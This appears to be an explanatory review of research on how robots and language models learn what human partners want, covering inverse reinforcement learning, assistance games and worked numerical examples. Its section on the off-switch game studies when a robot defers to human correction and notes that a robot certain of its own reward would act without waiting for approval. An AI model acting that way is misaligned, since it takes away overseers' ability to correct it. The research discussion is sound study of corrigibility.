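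The models may also have been imitating people. Bose (2026) warns in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that a model can reproduce the result of a famous experiment without having the bias that the experiment measures in people. One OpenAI model never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer when the prompt described a routine task, but did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the classic conformity experiment. Choi and colleagues did not name the false consensus effect, but they used stories from the original research on it and asked the models to play students. In the supermarket story, GPT-4 and Claude 3 showed larger gaps when playing Korean students than when playing American ones, a difference that earlier research had found in real students. The models may have been predicting what each student would say about other people.

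### Expecting people to be more rational than they are

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's choices. It used 9,831 pairs of gambles, and at least 15 people had chosen between the gambles in each pair. In one task the models predicted which gamble a person would pick, and in another they picked for themselves.

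The next table shows how closely the predictions and the models' own choices followed the rule of picking the gamble with the higher expected payout. A correlation of 1 would mean following the rule every time. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Predictions of people | Model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.52 |
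| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices followed the rule almost as closely as its own choices did. The correlation between the two must have been at least 0.75, because both were so close to the same rule. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, both correlations with the rule fell below 0.3. Its predictions with reasoning had a correlation of 0.61 with people's actual choices, somewhat higher than the rule's own correlation with those choices.

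This error differs from the own-reward assumption, although it looks like projection. The prompts specified that the person wanted to win as many dollars as possible, so the models didn't have to infer the person's goal. They were wrong about how people choose between gambles when they want money. A travel assistant might misjudge a customer's goal and book the cheapest flight because it wrongly assumes that the customer cares only about price. Another assistant might know that the customer wants to save money but wrongly expect them to add up every baggage fee. The first assistant needs to learn the customer's reward weights, while the second needs a better model of how people make decisions, such as the one Kwon and colleagues used for their tower-building robot.

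GPT-4o also didn't expect everyone to choose as it did. When researchers asked it to predict a monkey's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the rule, compared with about 0.97 for various descriptions of people. The monkey predictions were also closer to what people had done than the predictions for people were (0.63 against about 0.54). GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational choices but underestimated how often people make them.

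Language models may have learned from human writing to treat people as rational, because people also tend to treat others this way. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models how strongly someone's choice between bags of sweets suggested that they liked a particular colour. Taking one sweet instead of a bag of several others, for example, is strong evidence of liking its colour. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Neither the people nor the model had much reason to favour one colour, so a shared assumption about how people choose explains this agreement better than each projecting their own tastes.

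### A building task with private goals

A wrong guess about a person's goal does more harm when a robot acts on it. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, using a task based on the board game La Boca. A person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces in a space four cells wide, deep and high. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures. The robot may therefore place a piece that fits its own picture but conflicts with the person's.

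The researchers compared three ways of controlling the robot. The first used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and inferred the person's picture in a separate step. For each of four possible pictures, the model predicted what someone with that picture would do, compared the prediction with what the person had done, and adjusted the picture's probability. The second used the same model without the inference step. The third was a policy trained by self-play.

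Five graduate students worked with all three in random order and rated their trust in the robot before starting and after each one. Their average rating at the start was 68.6.

| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Self-play policy | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

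Four participants gave up on the self-play robot out of frustration, so its average of 10.2 steps mostly reflects unfinished attempts. In simulation, two self-play policies finished all ten of their tasks in an average of five steps, but a self-play policy paired with a language model finished none. Agents trained by self-play for Overcooked also struggled with unfamiliar partners. The self-play policy didn't take the participants' words as input, while both language-model robots could discuss the plan. It may therefore have done poorly as much because it couldn't talk as because it expected the wrong kind of partner.

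The comparison between the two language-model robots is fairer, but they differed by only 1.2 steps and about 4 points of trust. With five participants, that could easily be chance. The inference also had little opportunity to help, because it ran only every second step and most tasks ended after two updates. The probability of the correct picture started at one in four and did rise on average after each update.

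The study doesn't show whether the model without the inference step was projecting its own goal. That model kept no explicit estimate of the person's picture, but it could still use the conversation and the person's moves. Mangalindan and colleagues did not include a robot that assumed the person had the same picture as itself, which would have been the closest counterpart to the non-learner. Such a robot would be wrong about what the person had seen, even though they shared the goal of building a structure that matched both pictures.

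### Newer models and what remains untested

There is weak evidence that language models project their preferences onto people, and stronger evidence that they overestimate how rationally people choose. All of it comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a 2026 model's preferences with its predictions of what people want.

Newer research has mostly tested how models themselves choose. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned before answering maximised expected gains by default, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also found that the risky choices of leading reasoning models were close to rational. Neither result shows whether these models expect the same of people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 12 classic studies, including the false consensus experiment, on 10 models. But it scored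 how closely the models reproduced human results, so a model could score well on that experiment by projecting its own choices or by imitating people who project theirs.

A working paper by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) for the US National Bureau of Economic Research gives a reason to test preferences and reasoning separately. They gave leading models experiments that had revealed biases in people. Larger or more advanced models answered questions about preferences more as people do. On questions about beliefs, the most advanced models often gave rational answers where people tend to make mistakes. If this pattern holds, a model's own preferences are becoming a better guide to what people want, but the model is increasingly likely to be wrong if it assumes that people reason as it does.

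Researchers could test this directly with the tasks in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They could ask each of the 20 models, in a new conversation, which tasks people would choose, and then give people the same choices. If models project their preferences onto people, the models that most dislike tedious work should overestimate people's dislike of it the most.

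## How can a robot learn its partner's reward while they work?

A robot can use its partner's choices as evidence of what the partner wants. The two learning robots in the Michigan experiments did this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces to a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir. The robot gives every possible set of reward weights a probability. It then raises the probability of weights that explain the person's choices well and lowers the probability of the others.

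The robot starts from a prior and needs a model of how weights lead to choices, such as the bounded rationality model. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × chance that a person with weight w would make this choice

The symbol ∝ means that the robot then rescales the results, as Smith and Zhang's robot did when learning its partner's attitude to risk. Bhat and colleagues' search robot uses the mean of the distribution when it needs a single number for the human's weight on health.

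### One update in the search task

Suppose the robot knows that the soldier's weight on health is either 0.3 or 0.8 and considers both equally likely. The drone reports a 60% chance of a threat, and the robot advises against armour. Trust is 0.5, and the rationality coefficient κ is 1.

A soldier with a weight of 0.8 scores wearing armour at −2 and going without it at −4.8. Choosing alone, this soldier would go without armour about 6% of the time. A soldier with a weight of 0.3 scores the same options at −7 and −1.8, and would go without armour over 99% of the time when choosing alone.

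The robot puts these figures into the acceptance rule, in which a soldier either follows the advice out of trust or chooses alone. The cautious soldier would refuse the advice 47% of the time and the other soldier 0.27% of the time. A refusal is therefore about 172 times as likely from the cautious soldier, so if the human uses armour against the advice, the robot's belief in 0.8 rises from one half to 0.99. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because the cautious soldier would accept 53% of the time.

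| What the human does | Trust | Belief in a weight of 0.8 | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not chosen yet | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Uses armour anyway | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Accepts the advice | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Accepts the advice | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Trust doesn't affect the robot's update after a refusal. In this model, people refuse only when they choose alone, which happens with probability 1 − t whatever their weights. This factor multiplies the chance of a refusal for both soldiers, so it cancels when the robot compares them.

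Trust doesn't cancel after an acceptance, because both soldiers are equally likely to follow the advice out of trust. At a trust of 0.9, the cautious soldier accepts 91% of the time and the other soldier almost always, so the robot can hardly tell them apart. It would need about six acceptances at this level of trust to learn as much as it would from one at 0.5.

A trusted robot therefore learns little from agreement, and it also sees fewer refusals. If every site were like this one, the cautious soldier would first refuse after about two sites on average if trust were 0.5, but after about eleven if trust were 0.9. Until then, the robot would keep giving bad advice to someone who mostly followed it. In the full model, the soldier's trust would fall as the advice failed, so refusals would become more common and the robot would learn faster.

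The example allows only two weights to keep the arithmetic short, but the pattern is the same with a full range of weights. If the robot starts with all weights from 0 to 1 equally likely, as in Experiment 2, the same refusal raises its estimate from 0.50 to 0.80. An acceptance lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.43 at a trust of 0.5, and to 0.49 at a trust of 0.9. One refusal still leaves a wide range of possible weights, because anyone with a weight above about 0.63 would want armour at this site. Choices at sites with other threat levels would narrow the range.

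### Is the mean a good estimate?

Before the soldier chooses, the mean weight in the example is 0.55, which neither soldier has. The robot can still use this mean to decide what would be best for the soldier at one site. The reward is a weighted sum, so averaging the rewards over the possible weights gives the same answer as using the average weight.

Predictions are different, because the chance of a choice doesn't change in a straight line as the weight changes. A robot that used 0.55 would expect a soldier choosing alone to go without armour 77% of the time, but the average chance over the two possible soldiers is 53%. A robot can avoid this error by making a prediction for each possible weight and then averaging the predictions.

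*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes another objection, which Choi and Kim raised in 2011. The mean can produce a reward function whose best policy contradicts the behaviour the robot has just observed. Suppose the robot initially gave a weight of 0.8 only a 1% chance. After one refusal, it would give 0.8 a 63% chance, and its mean weight would be 0.62. At that weight, armour is not quite worth using when the chance of a threat is 60%, so the robot would repeat the advice the soldier had just refused.

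Choi and Kim proposed using the most probable reward function instead, which here would mean a weight of 0.8 and advice to use armour. But using the mean is defensible in this case. By the soldier's own reward function, a soldier with a weight of 0.3 loses 5.2 points on average by using armour, while one with a weight of 0.8 loses 2.8 by going without it. There is a 37% chance that the soldier's weight is 0.3, so repeating the advice to go without armour is slightly better on average, though it might annoy a soldier who had just refused it.

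### Demonstrations and what they leave out

The search robot learns from choices the human has to make anyway. People can also teach a robot deliberately, for instance by showing it how to do the task. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats a demonstration as a series of choices and multiplies their probabilities. It uses the same exponential rule as the search robot but scores each action by the reward it leads to in the long run, since a good first step may bring reward only later.

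The search robot has only one unknown number to learn. When a reward function has many unknown weights, there are too many combinations to give each one its own probability. The robot can instead sample reward functions, drawing more probable ones more often, and average them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Ramachandran and Amir's original method as working this way.

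Demonstrations can mislead a robot when the person is thinking about something else. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and it sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it, and the usual methods assume that the person doesn't care.

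Their robot looks for features of the task that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks a language model which ones are likely to matter. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations. The researchers tested these messages with 12 people and a real robot arm, and scored the robot's preferred movements from 0 to 1 under the true reward. Three new demonstrations per task raised the score by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance.

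This gain also depended on the robot accounting for what people were attending to when it learned from their demonstrations. It gave the new demonstrations more influence over the feature it had named and less over the others. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017.

### Stated preferences and physical corrections

A robot could also ask people for their weights. People in the Michigan experiments stated a weight on Bhat and colleagues' slider, but the robots learned from participants' choices instead. A stated weight has to be converted to the robot's units, because the two scales may differ, as they may have in Experiment 2. The robot could then use the converted weight as its prior and correct it using later choices.

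People who work within reach of a robot can also push it. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug too high above the table and someone pushes the arm down. Most controllers yield to the push and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. In its model, the human's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's angle and its distance from the table, minus a penalty for the effort of pushing, so the person won't push without a reason.

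The robot adjusts its weights immediately and finishes the task with the new ones. Because it has learned a preference and not just a new path, it can apply it elsewhere. For example, if the person has moved the robot closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second.

A robot can learn something from a push that the person didn't mean to teach. Someone who lowers the mug may tilt it by accident, and the robot could conclude that they don't mind a tilted mug. Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each push change only the weight of the feature most closely related to it. As a result, a person who wants to change two things at once may have to push twice. In their first user study, people taught a real arm during the task, and they preferred the robot that learned from their pushes.

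### Asking targeted questions

A robot can also show someone two possible movements and ask which they prefer. Answering takes less physical effort than guiding the robot's arm, but a badly chosen question teaches the robot little. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses known gaps in earlier demonstrations to choose better questions.

The method first corrects the beliefs the robot formed from those demonstrations. It keeps the estimated weights for features the person taught well and treats the weights of neglected features as unknown. For features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes weights near zero. The robot then picks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the two movements in the question usually differ in those features.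 The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

In the standard method, the robot treats the demonstrations as correct, so it uses its first questions to correct their errors. Merker and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations of an arm carrying either a kitchen utensil or a cup of coffee. The simulated teacher ignored one or two important features in its ten demonstrations. Across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the new method scored an average of 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

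Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the corrected beliefs, and with and without the message about what to focus on. Each change significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. The message also made questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But people didn't significantly prefer it, and some disliked focusing on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The simulations partly support this complaint. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, focused questions helped early on, but the learned reward got worse after more questions. The answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

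Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of another 12 people who had guided a robot arm by hand. Ratings of physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant, so the evidence that questions are easier is mainly about physical effort.

The study with people gave the robot two advantages it wouldn't have in someone's kitchen. The researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, so it couldn't target the wrong ones. They also told participants what the robot should aim for and showed them three good movements. The results therefore show how well people can pass on preferences that someone has given them, which may be easier than working out their own.

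For the search robot, asking a question should also make the soldier's response depend less on trust. A trusting person may simply go along with a recommended action, but there would be no recommendation to follow if the robot asked whether the soldier would rather risk an injury or lose 15 seconds.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several of these sources in simulation. Their robots had to learn to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The robots needed the least feedback when they learned from corrections, but the person had to watch them constantly. They needed much more feedback when the person approved or rejected individual actions. Combining two kinds of feedback generally helped, though the best order depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing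 task and after them in the vase task. Anand and Saisubramanian therefore let the robot choose what to ask for, based on how informative each kind of feedback has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to provide it. The simulated people always answered accurately, so the comparison may overstate how well corrections work, since real people often make them imprecisely.

### Modelling a partner on oneself

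Whatever evidence it uses, a robot needs to know how someone with a particular goal would act. It could assume that its partner would act as the robot itself would with that goal. The robot can assume this without assuming that the two share a goal, as *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) shows with a method called Self Other-Modeling.

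Each agent has a neural network that calculates the probability of each action from the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess about the other player's goal. To infer the other player's goal, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess to make the action it has just seen more probable. In most of the experiments, it made ten adjustments after every move.

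One test was a game in which two agents collect coins of three colours on a grid. The game assigns each agent a colour that the other can't see. Both agents receive the same reward:

reward = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other agent's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)²

Suppose the agents' colours are orange and cyan. They earn 8 points if together they collect two orange and two cyan coins, but only 4 if they also collect two red ones. If the orange agent assumed its partner's colour was also orange, it would avoid cyan coins as if they were red, even with a perfect model of how players move towards coins.

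The agents with Self Other-Modeling learned to collect more coins of their partner's colour than of the unwanted colour. Agents that learned to predict their partner's moves without estimating the partner's goal guessed about half of those moves correctly, but they collected as many unwanted coins as coins of their partner's colour. They could predict some of the partner's moves without learning which coins the partner needed.

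Raileanu and colleagues also tested a competitive game, in which two agents needed some of the same scarce ingredients for different recipes. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the simpler methods. Across these two games and a third about opening doors, the agents worked out the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, about 80% of these successes came within the first five steps.

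These agents had the advantage of playing with other trained agents. A person might walk past an orange coin because they didn't notice it, and the agent would take this as evidence about their colour. Raileanu and colleagues list partners who differ from the agent as a problem for future work. Bhat and colleagues' search robot makes a milder assumption of the same kind. It allows the human to be inconsistent and to weigh the two costs differently, but it still assumes that they see the same costs and measure them as it does.

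### When people and robots learn about each other

A person who knows what a robot is trying to do can give it more useful feedback. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied how people and robots learn from each other, with 135 participants. Each participant commanded three simulated robot scouts that had to find a safe path across an unknown map. The scouts had to balance saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the area and collecting resources. The game gave each participant a weight for each goal, and the scouts began by weighting all four equally.

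In every round, each scout proposed a move, which the participant accepted or rejected. The scouts then updated their estimate of the weights and planned with the new estimate, as the Michigan team's adaptive learner does. They assumed that people tend to accept proposals that fit their values, and that people answer in order to teach, favouring feedback that brings the scouts' estimate closer to the true weights.

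Yuan and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a short reason for each, and the third also saw a fuller explanation of gains, costs and the scouts' current weights. They measured learning by the rank correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true weights, which is 1 when the two rank the goals identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals were tied, these values would mean that the scouts had put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order.

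All three groups of scouts used the same learning method, so the differences came from people's feedback. Someone who knows that a scout is taking a detour to collect resources can reject the detour because resources don't matter. Without that information, they may reject it for some other reason and teach the scout the wrong lesson.

Participants also estimated the scouts' current weights during the game. Those who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end than at the beginning. Both groups that received explanations improved, and full explanations helped more than short ones. The scouts' estimates of the participants settled after about a quarter of the game. The participants' estimates of the scouts settled halfway through with full explanations and three-quarters of the way through with short ones.

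Full explanations improved people's understanding of the scouts but did not help the scouts significantly more than short ones did. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had too much else to think about, or that accepting or rejecting proposals was too coarse a way to use what they knew. Three proposals per round allowed only eight combinations of answers.

Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers think people had little reason to distrust the scouts because they always reached their destination. Yuan and colleagues' scouts tried to learn and adopt the participant's goals in every group, so the experiment tested what explanations add to a robot that is already adapting. The result is therefore consistent with the Michigan experiments, where trust rose when the robot adopted the person's goals after starting from a poor guess.

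## What changes if the robot starts out uncertain about what the human wants?

The Michigan team's adaptive learner learned from whatever the soldier happened to choose. A robot can also plan around what it doesn't know, for instance by asking a question before it acts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a formal model for this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same setting and always receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's weights, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over the possible weights, and the human knows that prior.

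An assistance game differs from the own-reward assumption, although the robot and human share a reward function in both. In an assistance game, the shared reward is the human's. The robot aims to maximise it from the start, but has to find out what it is. Unlike the non-learner, the robot has no weights of its own to attribute to the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee to explain why the robot should serve the human's reward function instead of copying it. A robot that watches someone get up in the morning may learn that they want coffee. If it copied that reward function literally, it would want coffee for itself rather than want the person to have it. The adaptive learner avoids this problem because its reward function depends on the soldier's health and the length of the mission, which are the same no matter who evaluates them.

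### How much is a question worth?

In the earlier example, the soldier's weight on health is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and the site has a 60% chance of a threat. An injury and a delay still carry a penalty of 10 each. Suppose the soldier will follow any advice and will answer truthfully if the robot asks whether health or time matters more.

| What the robot does | Expected cost if the weight is 0.3 | Expected cost if the weight is 0.8 | Average |
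|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against armour | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Advises armour | 7.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Asks, then advises | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

If the robot doesn't ask, it does best to advise against armour, at an average cost of 3.3. If it asks, it can give either soldier the advice that suits them, and the average falls to 1.9. The robot should therefore ask if the question costs less than the 1.4 it saves. If a time cost of 10 corresponds to the 15 seconds that armour took in the experiments, a question that takes less than about 4.7 seconds would be worth asking for this site alone. A longer question could be worthwhile if the robot can use the answer again at later sites.

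A robot certain that the human's weight is 0.4, like its own, expects a cost of 2.4 without armour and 6 with it. No answer could change its advice, so it sees no value in asking. A robot with the right prior can make the same mistake if it plans as if the weight were certain to be the mean, 0.55. It gets the average costs right, but it would also advise against armour and skip the question. To recognise that a question is useful, a robot has to work out what it would do after each possible answer.

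### When does a robot have a reason to defer?

A veto can give the robot the same information as an answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or press its off switch. Let U be how much better the action is for the human than switching off. The robot's incentive to wait is then:

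incentive = average of (U × chance that the human approves) − the larger of (average of U) and 0

In the search task, suppose the action is going in without armour, and a veto means that the soldier uses armour instead. Going without is better by 5.2 for a soldier with a weight of 0.3 and worse by 2.8 for one with a weight of 0.8. Acting at once therefore gains an average of 1.2 over always using armour. If the robot waits, the soldier approves when the weight is 0.3 and refuses when it is 0.8, so the average gain is 2.6. The incentive to wait is the difference, 1.4, which is the same as the value of the question.

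Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the choice that is best for them, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. A robot that is certain of the reward has no such incentive. With a weight of 0.4, it calculates that going without armour is better by 3.6. It gains nothing by waiting for a soldier who never errs, and it expects to lose by waiting for one who sometimes does. If the actual soldier has a weight of 0.8 and refuses, the robot treats the refusal as an error. The own-reward assumption therefore gives the robot a reason to act without waiting for the only person who could correct it.

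Uncertainty isn't enough to make the robot defer if the human chooses badly. Under the bounded rationality model with κ at 1, waiting for the soldier's approval is still worth about 1.3. The value falls to zero when κ is about 0.14, where the soldier chooses correctly only about 64% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, for several models of human error, that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

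In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The case for waiting also depends on the human knowing everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the human does not. An AI assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

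| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for approval, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could leave every decision to the user. The soldier in the Michigan game had this kind of information, because the drone's estimate appeared on the soldier's screen. But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human somewhat more information, but not all of it, can make the best assistant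 defer less.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three other assumptions behind the result: that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. Small changes to these assumptions can also produce a robot that doesn't defer. In the search task, for example, a robot that needed ten seconds to ask its question would do better to guess at a single site.

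### Teaching through actions

A human who knows that the robot is uncertain has a reason to choose actions that show it what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person who makes two office supplies, after which a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so making two staples scores 1.02 and making one of each scores 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 points at first but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

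Making one of each is the better choice for anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would choose it only at exactly 0.5. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people ignore the robot, so it can misinterpret someone who is trying to help it learn. Teaching can still help a robot that makes this assumption. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot interpreted demonstrations in the standard way but still performed significantly better after ones chosen to inform it than after expert ones.

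A robot can also expect the human to teach. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call such a robot "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose certain words. A "literal" robot interprets each action as if the human were simply doing the task. In their example, a person wants soup but the robot expects salad, which needs spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. The literal robot doesn't draw this conclusion, because it assumes the person acts as though the robot already knew the recipe.

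With four possible recipes and fairly consistent simulated humans, the pragmatic robot and a teaching human cooked the right meal 97% of the time. A literal robot and a human who ignored the robot's uncertainty did so 46% of the time. When the simulated humans chose much more erratically, the figures were 29% and 24%. The two pairs differed in both the robot and the human, so the comparison doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would do with a person who isn't teaching.

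Milli and Dragan (2019) studied that mismatch in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who isn't teaching may take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher will always take the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic one becomes certain. If the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot may be wrong.

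Milli and Dragan prove that a robot never does better by wrongly expecting a teacher than by wrongly expecting someone who isn't teaching. By definition, a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher when paired with a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, can't do better with a non-teacher than the literal robot does, because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a non-teacher.

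They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had walked through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people knew that another person would learn from their path. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours more accurately when people weren't teaching. When people were teaching, it was still slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't significant. One reason may be that people taught inconsistently. Only 70% of those with a reason to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than the model of someone who wasn't teaching. Inconsistency explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot was still right 90% of the time with simulated people who taught that inconsistently.

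Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue for the pragmatic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, with the person going first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape. If the person puts a block at the side, the literal robot raises this to only 33%, because someone building the tall shape might have done the same. It then puts its block on top. If the person puts the first block on top, the wide shape is impossible. The person therefore can't get the wide shape from the literal robot whenever its initial belief in that shape is below one third.

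The pragmatic robot reasons that a teacher who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top block, since only that shape needs one, so it takes a side block as a signal for the wide shape. Signalling this way takes no extra work, because the person can build the tall shape in either order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra work, the robot can learn the goal from a single action and the pair can do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their method for finding the signals is about as fast as planning for a known goal.

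The proof assumes that human and robot are almost perfectly rational and work out the same signals independently. So far, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have tested the method only on a simulated version of the block task. With a 20% prior on the wide shape, the literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, whether or not the person is teaching. The pragmatic robot is always right when the person is teaching. But someone who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching will start at the side half the time, so the pragmatic robot is right only 60% of the time with people who aren't teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot gives people more control, which is true for anyone who knows the signals. A designer might therefore choose the pragmatic robot for a regular user who can learn the signals, and the literal robot for strangers.

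### A building task with 10^400 possible goals

In a realistic assistance game, the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have and everything it might learn along the way. Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees a house plan and builds the house with an assistant that can't see the plan. There are about 10^400 possible houses. Each correct action, such as placing the right block, earns them both a point, and each incorrect action loses them both a point.

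With a standard method that learns directly from rewards, most of the assistant's guesses lost points early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to help. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. It also proposes promising actions and estimates how many points will follow. The program then searches through possible sequences of moves and scores them using the network's predictions of the house. With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

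How well an AssistanceZero assistant performs depends on the simulated human it trains with. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and assistants trained with these builders did worst. Assistants did best when they trained with a model that imitated recordings of five people and also planned ahead. An assistant that expects efficient partners is therefore at a disadvantage even when it makes no assumption about which house they want.

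Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's AI products. One predicted what the human would do next and acted when it was confident. The other received further training to imitate a human assistant.

| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of house built by assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
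| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

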